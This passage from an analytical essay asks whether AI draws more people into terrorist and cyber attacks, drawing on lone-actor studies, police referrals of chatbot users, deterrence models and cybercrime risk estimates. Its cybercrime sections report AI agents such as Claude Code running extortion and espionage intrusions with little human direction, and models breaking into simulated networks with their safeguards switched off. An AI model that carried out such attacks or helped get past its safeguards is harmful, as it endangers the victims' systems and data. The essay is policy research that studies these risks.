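Whether switching weapons saves lives also depends on how many people the new weapon would kill if it worked. The table's gunman would kill 6.65 people on average. If he switches to a poison that would kill 20, the switch saves lives on average as long as his chance of success is below one in three. In Righetti's model, each release of a contagious virus would kill 500,000 people on average, so switching to a virus would save lives on average only if fewer than one attempt in 75,000 ended in a release. Righetti's central estimates for people without a science degree, his least able group, imply that about one in 3,000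 would.

On those estimates, diverting an attacker to a virus would nearly always save a few lives, but the rare successful attack would kill so many people that diversion would do more harm than good on average. The argument that diversion saves lives is much stronger for poisons and bombs.

### When the project fails

Someone whose project fails may turn to a simpler attack, as Aum Shinrikyo did when it moved from biological weapons to sarin. The delay still has some value, because the person may calm down or the police may find them, but a grievance can easily last longer than a few months of failed experiments.

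In *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018) studied 55 lone actors in Europe and North America. They argue that most people can't stay motivated without some sense that the attack is doable, so repeated failure might end a person's wish to attack. But many of the 55 seem to have wanted to do something violent, and to have started gathering the means, before giving much thought to what they would do. Someone like that could give up on a poison and use whatever else was available.

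The diversion argument also applies only to people who would have attacked anyway. Suppose AI diverts ten would-be gunmen to making a poison and leads another 40 people, who would otherwise have done nothing, to try the same. If all 50 fail and a quarter of them then attack with guns, there will be 12 or 13 shootings instead of ten. In this example, the number of shootings falls only if fewer than one in five of those who fail turn to guns. Nobody seems to have measured this share for real attackers.

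### Help with simple attacks

AI can also make simple attacks more effective, which gives people less reason to choose a difficult weapon. In *Overlooking the obvious*, published in Breaking Defense in September 2026, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued that AI is most likely to increase terrorist violence by improving conventional attacks. Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives. Many of their attacks fail because of incompetence or poor logistics, and AI can help with both.

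Brobst compares pairs of similar attacks and attributes most of the difference in deaths within each pair to knowledge, planning and logistics. The Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 killed five people by his count, and the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168. The San Bernardino attack of 2015 killed 14, and the Islamic State's attacks in Paris that year killed 130. But the Oklahoma City bombers had learned partly from military training and the Paris attackers belonged to an organisation, and a chatbot can replace only some of what these provided.

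He is probably right that simple attacks are likelier. Far more people already attempt them, so even a small improvement would affect many attacks. This weakens the diversion argument, since a person who asks a chatbot about several methods may find that the simple ones look easier too. An accurate answer about how hard a poison is to make could even lead them back to using a gun.

### How often lone attackers give themselves away

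More attempts also expose more would-be attackers to detection, especially if the newcomers are clumsy. Lone actors are often careless about secrecy, but the three studies that researchers usually cite on this counted different things.

Schuurman and colleagues found that 26% of their 55 lone actors had told someone about a specific intention, such as killing a particular person. A third expressed a wish to carry out an unspecified attack, and 58% gave others the impression that they were involved in something suspicious and possibly violent. The researchers mostly chose cases with plenty of information about the preparations, so people who talked may be overrepresented.

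Ellis and colleagues found that 46% of the 120 lone actors in their database revealed something about their views or plans. They list three kinds of disclosure, with 35% revealing only extreme views, 44% some intention to act and 21% details of the attack. These figures add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of the 46%, which would mean that only about one lone actor in ten shared details of a planned attack. The 21% is often quoted as if it applied to all lone actors, for example by Righetti.

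The highest figure comes from Hamm and Spaaij, who found that 76% of 45 American lone attackers between 2001 and 2013 had broadcast their intent. They counted hints as well as explicit threats, and some of these came only hours before the attack. On the morning of a shooting at Los Angeles airport in 2013, the gunman texted his brother a message that hinted at suicide. Their father called the police, but officers reached the gunman's home about 45 minutes after the shooting began.

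These figures don't mean that police stopped the people who talked. In the study by Schuurman and colleagues, 74% of the lone actors carried out an attack, though some of the attacks failed. Hamm and Spaaij attribute 45 attacks to the 45 attackers they studied. A warning helps only if someone recognises and reports it and the police then have time to act.

Lone actors can also go a long time without arrest. Smith, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Patterns of Lone Actor Terrorism in the United States*, found that lone actors were arrested an average of more than 1,900 days after their first act of preparation, compared with 370 days for members of groups. One likely reason is that lone actors left fewer traces. They had about 2.5 recorded preparatory acts per incident, while groups had 8.4. Groups also hold meetings, which give the police more chances to infiltrate them.

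The five-year average for lone actors measures the time until arrest, which may come long after an attack or a series of attacks, so it doesn't show how long a typical lone plot goes unnoticed. Smith and colleagues also found no difference between lone actors and groups in how long they spent planning. The average covers only about 19 people, the 6% of terrorists in the study who acted alone, and they were responsible for 65 incidents. If one of them had avoided arrest for 17 years, as the letter-bomber Theodore Kaczynski did, that person alone would have raised the average by more than 200 days.

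People working on difficult weapons are probably easier to detect than gunmen. Fewer than half of the European explosives plots became attacks, while every firearms plot did. One bomb-maker badly injured himself while testing a device, and the hospital's suspicions led to a search of his home.

Detection is least effective against the most capable people. Police and others prevented 18% of the attacks planned by Europeans with military training or experience, compared with 36% of those planned by people without it. Schuurman and colleagues warn that people who are careful about secrecy, such as Breivik and Kaczynski, are among the most dangerous. If AI leads many clumsy newcomers to attempt attacks, arrests could rise sharply without making it any harder for a capable attacker to succeed.

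### Chats that companies report to the police

Chatbots have created a new way for would-be attackers to reveal their plans. Someone who would never tell a friend may tell a chatbot, and the company that runs it may be monitoring the conversation.

In 2026 OpenAI reported a 25-year-old Florida man to the FBI after he told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on USA Today's coverage, says he began discussing the break-up with ChatGPT in March. In May, federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office, and police arrested him. He pleaded guilty in August to aggravated stalking and two other charges, and received eight years' probation.

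The woman had already saved many of his threatening messages to her, so the chats were not the only evidence. The chats also contained false or doubtful claims. He told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none, according to a Korean report by 박 (2026), *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*.

Anthropic has made similar reports. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling the company's chatbot, Claude, about her violent ideas. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), by the consultant Markus Brinsa, describes a second case, in San Francisco, in which a user allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. Brinsa writes that the two reports came within six weeks of each other and that the company has not published its threshold for reporting users.

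OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). The company gave no breakdown, so the figure could include many threats against partners and relatives and very few planned terrorist attacks. It also doesn't show how many referrals led to an arrest or turned out to be mistaken. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which would be a good place for those numbers.

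Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer, where no company sees the conversation or can report it. Fishman (2026) argues in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* that such models are less capable than the best commercial ones but good enough for many of the things terrorists want to do. Fishman co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers, and says this gives him a commercial interest in the subject.

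News about police referrals will probably encourage careful people to switch to private models. Companies would then lose sight of them, while still catching impulsive and careless people. But fear of a referral may also lead some half-interested users to drop the idea of an attack.

### When the police can't investigate everyone

More attempts could also reduce each attacker's chance of getting caught. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The Dynamics of Deterrence*, modelled this problem for crime in general. If the authorities can punish only a limited number of offenders, each offender faces a high risk when there are few of them, so most people are deterred. As the number of offenders grows, each one's risk falls and more people offend.

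Either situation can last. Kleiman's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) gives the example of a school class. The same children with the same teacher may end up well behaved or badly behaved because of accidents at the start, when they learn what they can get away with.

An example with invented numbers shows how a group of would-be attackers could shift from one situation to the other. Suppose 200 people are tempted to try a certain kind of attack, and the police can investigate 20 people a year and stop everyone they investigate. Ten of the 200 will try whatever the risk. The other 190 will try only if they think their chance of being investigated is below 50%.

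| Year | Attempts | Chance of investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 10 | 100% |
| AI hype persuades 35 more people to ignore the risk | 45 | 44% |
| Everyone else notices that the risk has fallen | 200 | 10% |

Even if the hype now faded completely, the number of attempts would stay high, because a 10% risk deters nobody in this group. To bring it back down, the police would have to investigate 100 people in a year, raising the risk to 50%. Once the 190 had noticed the higher risk and dropped out, the police could go back to 20 investigations. This is why Kleiman and Kilmer conclude that a temporary increase in enforcement can have a lasting effect, and that a credible threat can reduce both crime and the punishment imposed.

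They also found that deterring offenders takes less punishment if the authorities concentrate on some of them instead of choosing whom to punish at random. In the example, the police could tell 20 particular people that they were first in line. If those 20 stopped, the police could move on to the next 20. In *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016) used a related model and found that enforcement has more effect before an illegal market grows than afterwards.

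This applies poorly to rare, serious attacks. START has recorded only about 17 CBRN attempts a year worldwide. Even if the true number is many times higher, a government that learns of such a plot can assign a large team to it, and it would probably hire more investigators if plots became common. Police can't warn 20 would-be attackers that they are first in line without knowing who those people are. People planning an attack also have little idea what share of plots the police detect, so a fall in that share would not quickly attract others.

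Some attackers expect to die and have no reason to fear prison. As Schuurman and colleagues point out, they still don't want the police to stop them beforehand. The risk of detection may therefore matter to them.

The limit on police time is more realistic than the effect on deterrence. In the example, police could investigate everyone if there were 20 attempts, but 40 attempts would leave 20 people free to continue, even if the lower risk attracted nobody new. Of the lone actors studied by Schuurman and colleagues, 27% were already suspected of terrorism while they were preparing. The authorities did not always stop these people, perhaps partly because they had many other suspects to watch.

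### False alarms

Deciding which reports to take seriously can overload the police much more easily than investigating a known plot can. Imagine a chatbot with 100 million users, 100 of whom are preparing an attack. An automatic filter flags 90 of them, along with one in every 1,000 other users. That gives about 100,000 flags, only 90 of them correct. Even if human reviewers dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept every real case, the police would receive about 1,090 reports, and only one in 12 would concern a real attacker.

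A false alarm can send armed officers to a novelist, or to a lonely teenager who was only venting. It may also lead people with violent thoughts to stop talking about them, even to those who could help. If many reports turn out to be false alarms, officers may give less attention to a report of a real threat.

Schuurman and colleagues suggest looking for signs of both intention and capability, since far more people make threats than carry them out. AI makes these signs harder to judge, because a chatbot can write in minutes the kind of detailed plan that used to be a sign of weeks of work, even for someone who soon loses interest. Buying equipment or watching a target remains better evidence that someone is serious.

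People who try to make a weapon that could never work will also take up police time, because the police usually can't tell at first that a plan is hopeless and may need specialists to find out. Hamm and Spaaij noted that threats and aborted attacks by lone actors, including anthrax hoaxes, became more common in the United States after 2001. A hoax can set off a large emergency response even when the person has no weapon.

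### What others learn from a failure

Potential attackers can learn from other people's failures only if they hear about them. Someone who quietly gives up on making a poison doesn't discourage anyone else. Arrests get more attention, but a news report may suggest that the plotter was unlucky or careless even when the weapon would never have worked.

Terrorists have sometimes learned to avoid difficult attacks. *Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Ellis and Pantucci, 2016) describes how European security services became better at stopping large plots, and potential attackers turned to smaller ones that they thought were more likely to succeed. In 2014 the Islamic State's spokesman urged supporters to kill in any way they could, and its magazine advised them against "purchasing complex materials". The failure of complicated plots discouraged similar ones, but it also led the group to recommend simpler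 methods.

Successes can have the opposite effect. Hamm and Spaaij found evidence of copying in a third of their American cases. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda was at first sceptical of the plan for the September 11 attacks because of its scale and complexity. This shows that even an ambitious group may doubt a method that nobody has used. A single success with a new kind of weapon would remove that doubt for others, however many people had failed before.

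Failures can also teach people what to do differently. Accounts of past plots are scattered across court records, news reports and books, so learning from them used to take some effort. A chatbot can collect them in minutes and compare what went wrong. Boko Haram's AI units reportedly did something similar after their own attacks. Some of the chatbot's conclusions would be wrong, because public accounts often leave out why a plot really failed.

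OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, even when the information is available elsewhere online. Bot Mutiny reports that the limits cover reconstructions of attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers obtained them, and apply regardless of the user's age or reason for asking. These limits should make it harder to learn from earlier attackers.

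## Cybercrime, where attempts are frequent enough to count

Attacks with biological or chemical weapons are so rare that a change of two or three a year could be chance. Criminals attack computers millions of times a year, so any effect of AI on the number of attempts should be much easier to see. But AI could increase attacks by bringing in new offenders, helping existing offenders attack more often, or running attacks with almost no human work, so a rise in attacks would not by itself show that more people are attacking.

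Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 offenders each make 20 attempts a year, or 20,000 in all. The total rises to 22,000 if 100 new people join in at the same rate, if each existing offender makes 22 attempts, or if one of them sets up an automated system that makes 2,000 more. Victims would see the same number of attacks in each case, but only in the first would more people be attempting them.

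The number of attempts also depends heavily on how an attempt is defined. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) cite 493 million attempted ransomware attacks in 2022 in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. (Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) They assume that about 3,000 people carry out such attacks, which would mean about 450 attempts per person every day. The 493 million probably includes every phishing email or automated scan. Murray and colleagues start counting only when criminals try to break into a particular system, and they estimate that a group of ten people makes 200 attempts a year. If an attempt means a sustained effort, as in the definition used for weapons, the group's whole year of work might be a single attempt.

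### Offenders with little skill

One of the clearest cases of someone turning to crime because AI made it look easy comes from Japan. In May 2024, Tokyo police arrested a 25-year-old man with no background in computing who had used chatbots to write a ransomware program. According to Japanese press reports, he told police that he wanted to make easy money and thought he could do anything if he asked AI. Police reported no victims. This is only one suspect's account, but it describes a belief about AI leading to an attempt, which is missing from the files on terrorist plots.

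Japanese teenagers have done more damage. In February 2025, police announced the arrest of three boys aged 14 to 16 who had used ChatGPT to improve a program for getting into customer accounts at Rakuten Mobile, a phone company. They took out phone contracts in the customers' names and sold the contracts. In December 2025, police arrested a 17-year-old over an attack on a chain of internet cafés that exposed the records of about seven million customers. He had also used ChatGPT, but he had reportedly taught himself to program as a child and done well in a security competition, so his age doesn't mean he lacked skill.

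AI companies have published similar cases. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), people with few technical skills have used AI to develop ransomware, which would once have taken years of training. In one case, someone sold AI-generated ransomware to other criminals. A seller like this can bring in buyers who never use a chatbot themselves.

The same report describes North Koreans who use false identities to get remote programming jobs at foreign technology companies and earn money for their government. Some appeared unable to do basic technical work or write professional messages without AI. The government previously had to train such workers extensively. The motive already existed, so AI could increase the number of offenders simply by making up for the shortage of skilled people.

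The report's best-known case is weaker evidence that AI draws new people into cybercrime. One criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to steal data and threaten to publish it, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. The tool searched for ways in, chose which data to take and wrote the demands. But the criminal had given it a file of preferred methods, which suggests some experience. Anthropic compares the result to the work of a criminal team, so this looks like one offender making many more attempts.

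AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a less skilled attacker, a Russian-speaking individual or small group whose own technical ability Amazon's investigators rated as low to medium. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker broke into more than 600 firewalls (devices that control traffic into a network) in over 55 countries. The attacker got in by trying common passwords on firewalls that lacked a second login check, and relied on at least two commercial AI services for planning and programming.

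AI-written plans gave the attacker step-by-step instructions, time estimates and expected success rates. When a network did not match the plan, the attacker usually could not adapt, and noted repeated failures against up-to-date systems. The attacker then moved on to easier victims. Strong barriers protected the organisations that had them but hardly reduced the number of attempts, because the attacker could always try another target.

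AWS concludes that the campaign would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team. The investigators don't know what this person was doing before AI, so we can't tell whether AI led them to take up crime or made an already active minor criminal far more productive.

### Evidence that entry is limited

A larger collection of cases has the same problem. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account on the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

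Guru and colleagues conclude that the number of people using AI for cyberattacks is growing. They found that low- and mid-skill users were increasingly asking for help with working inside networks they had already entered, whereas earlier users had mostly asked for help with preparation. But they selected banned accounts that they had enough detail about, so the sample can't show how many offenders there are. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. It is also impossible to tell from a ban alone whether the account's owner was new to crime.

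The most dangerous user in their collection was clearly not a novice. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, the attackers built a system in which Claude Code carried out many stages of the attacks without waiting for instructions. They compromised government and infrastructure targets in several countries. When capable people automate their work in this way, the number of attacks can rise enormously without any new attackers.

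Some barriers to entry have little to do with programming. In a report for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would affect ransomware. Many ransomware attackers are affiliates, who rent the software from a larger criminal group and share the proceeds. Some experts thought the hardest step was getting accepted as an affiliate. LockBit, once the most active of these groups, had asked applicants for a one-bitcoin deposit. Other experts replied that newcomers could work alone with old ransomware code that is freely available. But victims are less likely to pay an unknown newcomer than a well-known group.

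In *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2020), Ben Collier and colleagues found that people who run criminal services spend much of their time maintaining servers and answering customers, and that boredom and burnout lead some to quit. A chatbot that answers customers could keep these people in business longer, which would increase the number of attacks even if nobody new were attracted to the work.

Official forecasts have given more weight to existing criminals. In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mainly by improving existing methods. It also expected AI to lower the barrier for novices. In May 2025, it forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. People still directed the espionage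 campaign six months later, but it came closer to full automation than the forecast might have led readers to expect.

### New groups and extra attempts in SaferAI's model

SaferAI's model separates the number of attackers from how often each one attacks:

*expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate × harm per success*

Murray and colleagues apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack. In the one they publish in most detail, groups of about ten people attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. The groups get in through software flaws, steal data, encrypt files and demand a ransom.

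To estimate the number of groups, they start with about 700 ransomware affiliates and assume that 200 of these are organised groups. They then keep only those that attack firms of this size, both steal and encrypt data, and enter through software flaws, which leaves about ten. For the success rate, they estimate the chance of getting through each stage of an attack, such as a 60% chance of breaking in and a 50% chance of then running malicious code. Multiplying the chances for all the stages gives an overall success rate of 6.4%. At that rate, 128 of the ten groups' 2,000 attempts a year succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million.

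To estimate the effect of AI, they asked a language model to answer as five different security experts. The table shows the most likely values. The success rates and total attempts in the AI columns come from multiplying the published estimates, as in the first column.

| | Little or no AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves every test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
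| Total attempts per year | 2,000 | 2,600 | 4,400 |
| Success rate | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Harm per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |

(The paper also gives a success rate of 1.6% for the AI of late 2025. That is the most common result in a set of random simulations, so it is not comparable with the 6.4%.)

With the AI of late 2025, the success rate rises by about 70% and the number of attempts by about 30%. In the last column, both more than double, and successful attacks rise from 128 to about 620. The "test tasks" come from two collections of hacking problems. The best models had solved about 93% of one collection by mid-2026, so the AI described in the last column is no longer far off.

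Most of the extra attempts in the last column come from additional groups. The number of groups rises by about 80%, while each group makes only 25% more attempts. The number of attempts per attacker was not the factor that changed the result most for any of the nine kinds of attack. The simulated experts reasoned that more attacks would require more infrastructure and increase a group's risk of detection.

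But an additional group in this model may not be new to crime. If one of the other 190 organised groups switched to attacking small firms through software flaws, the number in the table would go up by one. The experts disagreed about how many of the additional groups would be newcomers rather than existing criminals changing methods.

The estimates are also very uncertain. With the AI of late 2025, the plausible number of groups ranges from about 4 to 58. The nine human experts, who estimated the same factors, gave higher estimates than the language model of how much AI would increase the numbers of attackers and attempts. Murray and colleagues warn against using any of the figures to make decisions.

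### Extra attempts that mostly fail

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the number of extra attempts, but it combines attackers and attempts per attacker into a single volume term, so it doesn't separate new attackers from existing ones who attack more often. The paper converts AI companies' definitions of dangerous models into expected harm so that they can be compared. It divides an estimated $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage among ten kinds of attack, then estimates what would change if the public had access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

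Four of the ten show how much their assumptions vary. The last column follows from the others.

| Kind of attack | Attempts per year without AI | Extra attempts | Success rate without AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Rise in successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing logins by phishing | 80 million | 20% | 10% | 12% | 24% |
| Ransomware against smaller firms | 500,000 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 15% |
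| Using undiscovered flaws against well-defended organisations | 2,500 | 5% | 20% | 1% | 0.25% |
| Disrupting critical infrastructure | 60 | 2% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.04% |

Anterola and colleagues assume that, for the two hardest kinds of attack, AI attracts less skilled people and most of them fail. Against well-defended organisations, 125 extra attempts a year produce one or two extra successes, compared with the 500 that would happen anyway. Phishing has much weaker barriers, so 16 million extra attempts add nearly two million successes. If these assumptions are roughly right, barriers offset almost all the extra attempts at difficult attacks but none of those at easy ones.

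The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions are guesses, and no counts of real newcomers support them. They expect 10% more ransomware attempts against smaller firms, while SaferAI's estimates imply about 30% more with considerably weaker AI. The two papers define the attacks slightly differently, but the gap shows how little anyone knows about the number of attempts, even in a field with millions of them.

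The calculation also leaves out the help that AI gives to existing attackers, because it applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts. If the 12% rate applied to all 96 million phishing attempts, successes would rise by 3.5 million a year, not 1.9 million. Clymer and colleagues, by contrast, hold the number of attempts fixed, so they leave out any extra attempts that AI encourages.

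Automation could make both papers' volume figures far too low. Anterola and colleagues point out that if AI ran attacks by itself, one person might launch orders of magnitude more attempts than they could at human speed. The number of attacks would then depend more on computing power and money than on how many people wanted to commit crimes.

### Twice as many flaws and better attacks

By mid-November 2026, people had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, which implies that the number of exploited flaws rose roughly in line with the total.

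At that rate, attackers would exploit about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 the year before, even though the percentage would be the same. But a recorded flaw is not an attempted attack, and the people who find flaws are often trying to get them fixed. The figures therefore illustrate how the number of exploited flaws can grow with the total, but they don't show that the number of attackers has doubled.

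The success rate of attacks is probably rising too. Anterola and colleagues collect results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. No model had completed it before 2026. By that spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in two of ten tries and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten.

On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, so real attacks would succeed less often. But nobody had planted a way into the network, and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

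These results make it harder to assume that unskilled newcomers will fail. The attacker in Amazon's report could not adapt, and so failed whenever a network differed from the plan. A model that adapts by itself removes that barrier for anyone who can access it and get past its safeguards.

### Adverts that warned would-be customers

The best evidence that perception affects whether people enter cybercrime comes from booters, an older type of service. For a few tens of dollars a month, a booter will flood a website or a rival gamer's connection with traffic until it stops working. Customers need no technical skill. Many are teenagers, and some don't realise they are committing a crime.

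From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for Google adverts explaining that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. The adverts appeared when young people in the UK searched for booter services, which sell these attacks. *Booting the Booters* (Collier et al., 2019) compared the number of attacks in several countries over five years. Attacks on British targets had been growing but levelled off during the campaign, while attacks on American targets kept rising.

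The adverts changed only what people believed about the law and the risk of punishment. They didn't close any service or make an attack harder to carry out. The number of attacks stopped growing but did not collapse, which would make sense if the adverts mainly put off new customers and had less effect on existing ones.

The comparison was not a randomised experiment, so something other than the adverts may have slowed the growth in Britain. The data also record the victims' locations, not the attackers', though people who attack rival gamers often live in the same country as their victims.

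In the same study, well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks, and closing a single service reduced them only briefly. But after the FBI shut down a number of services at once and made arrests in December 2018, attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. Warning people while they are looking for a service may work better than news of a distant trial, and it costs much less than an international police operation.

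AI companies could test the same idea by adding a warning about the law to a random half of their refusals and comparing how many users tried again with and without the warning. Cybercrime requests are common enough that this test could detect even a fairly small effect.

### What carries over to physical weapons

Cybercriminals can fail often and still profit. A group that makes 200 attempts a year and succeeds 6.4% of the time can expect about 13 successes, enough for a good income. If one company's defences hold, the group can try another the same afternoon. Someone trying to make a biological weapon may lose months of work and most of their money in one failure. The same low success rate therefore offers much more protection against biological weapons than against cybercrime.

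Distance also makes cybercrime easier to start. An attacker can work from home, in a country whose police will not cooperate with the victim's, and a mistake is unlikely to injure anyone. A person making a weapon has to buy, store and handle materials. AI can change how dangerous those steps seem, but it can't make it possible to do them remotely.

The largest difference between cybercrime and mass murder is profit. SaferAI's figures imply ransom payments of about $2.1 million a year for each group, or perhaps $150,000 per member after costs. Murray and colleagues assume that a security professional in Russia earns about $30,000. Many people would like to earn five times their salary, and some will break the law to do it if it looks easy enough, whereas very few people want to kill strangers, however easy it looks. Making attacks seem easier would therefore probably increase cybercrime attempts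 by a larger percentage than attempts at mass murder.

Extortion with a weapon would be closer to cybercrime, since the attacker also wants money. But the attacker would have to collect the payment while a government searched for them on a scale that ransomware groups rarely face.

The effect of perception is more likely to carry over to other kinds of attack. The man in Tokyo who thought AI could do anything and the British teenagers who saw a police advert were reacting to beliefs about an offence they had not yet committed. Zawahiri's message about biological weapons describes the same kind of reaction in a man with entirely different aims. The reaction may be much stronger in some people than in others, but there is no obvious reason for it to occur only in those considering cybercrime.

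Numerical estimates from cybercrime are harder to apply to other kinds of attack. SaferAI's method multiplies an existing rate of attacks, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that it does not work for an attack that nobody currently attempts, such as amateurs trying to interfere with a uranium processing plant. If the starting number is zero, no percentage increase will change it. Righetti's model of epidemic weapons avoids this by assuming a small starting rate, but his estimates of that rate for science graduates differ by a factor of 30. Even a perfect measurement of how much AI increases cybercrime would not reduce that uncertainty.
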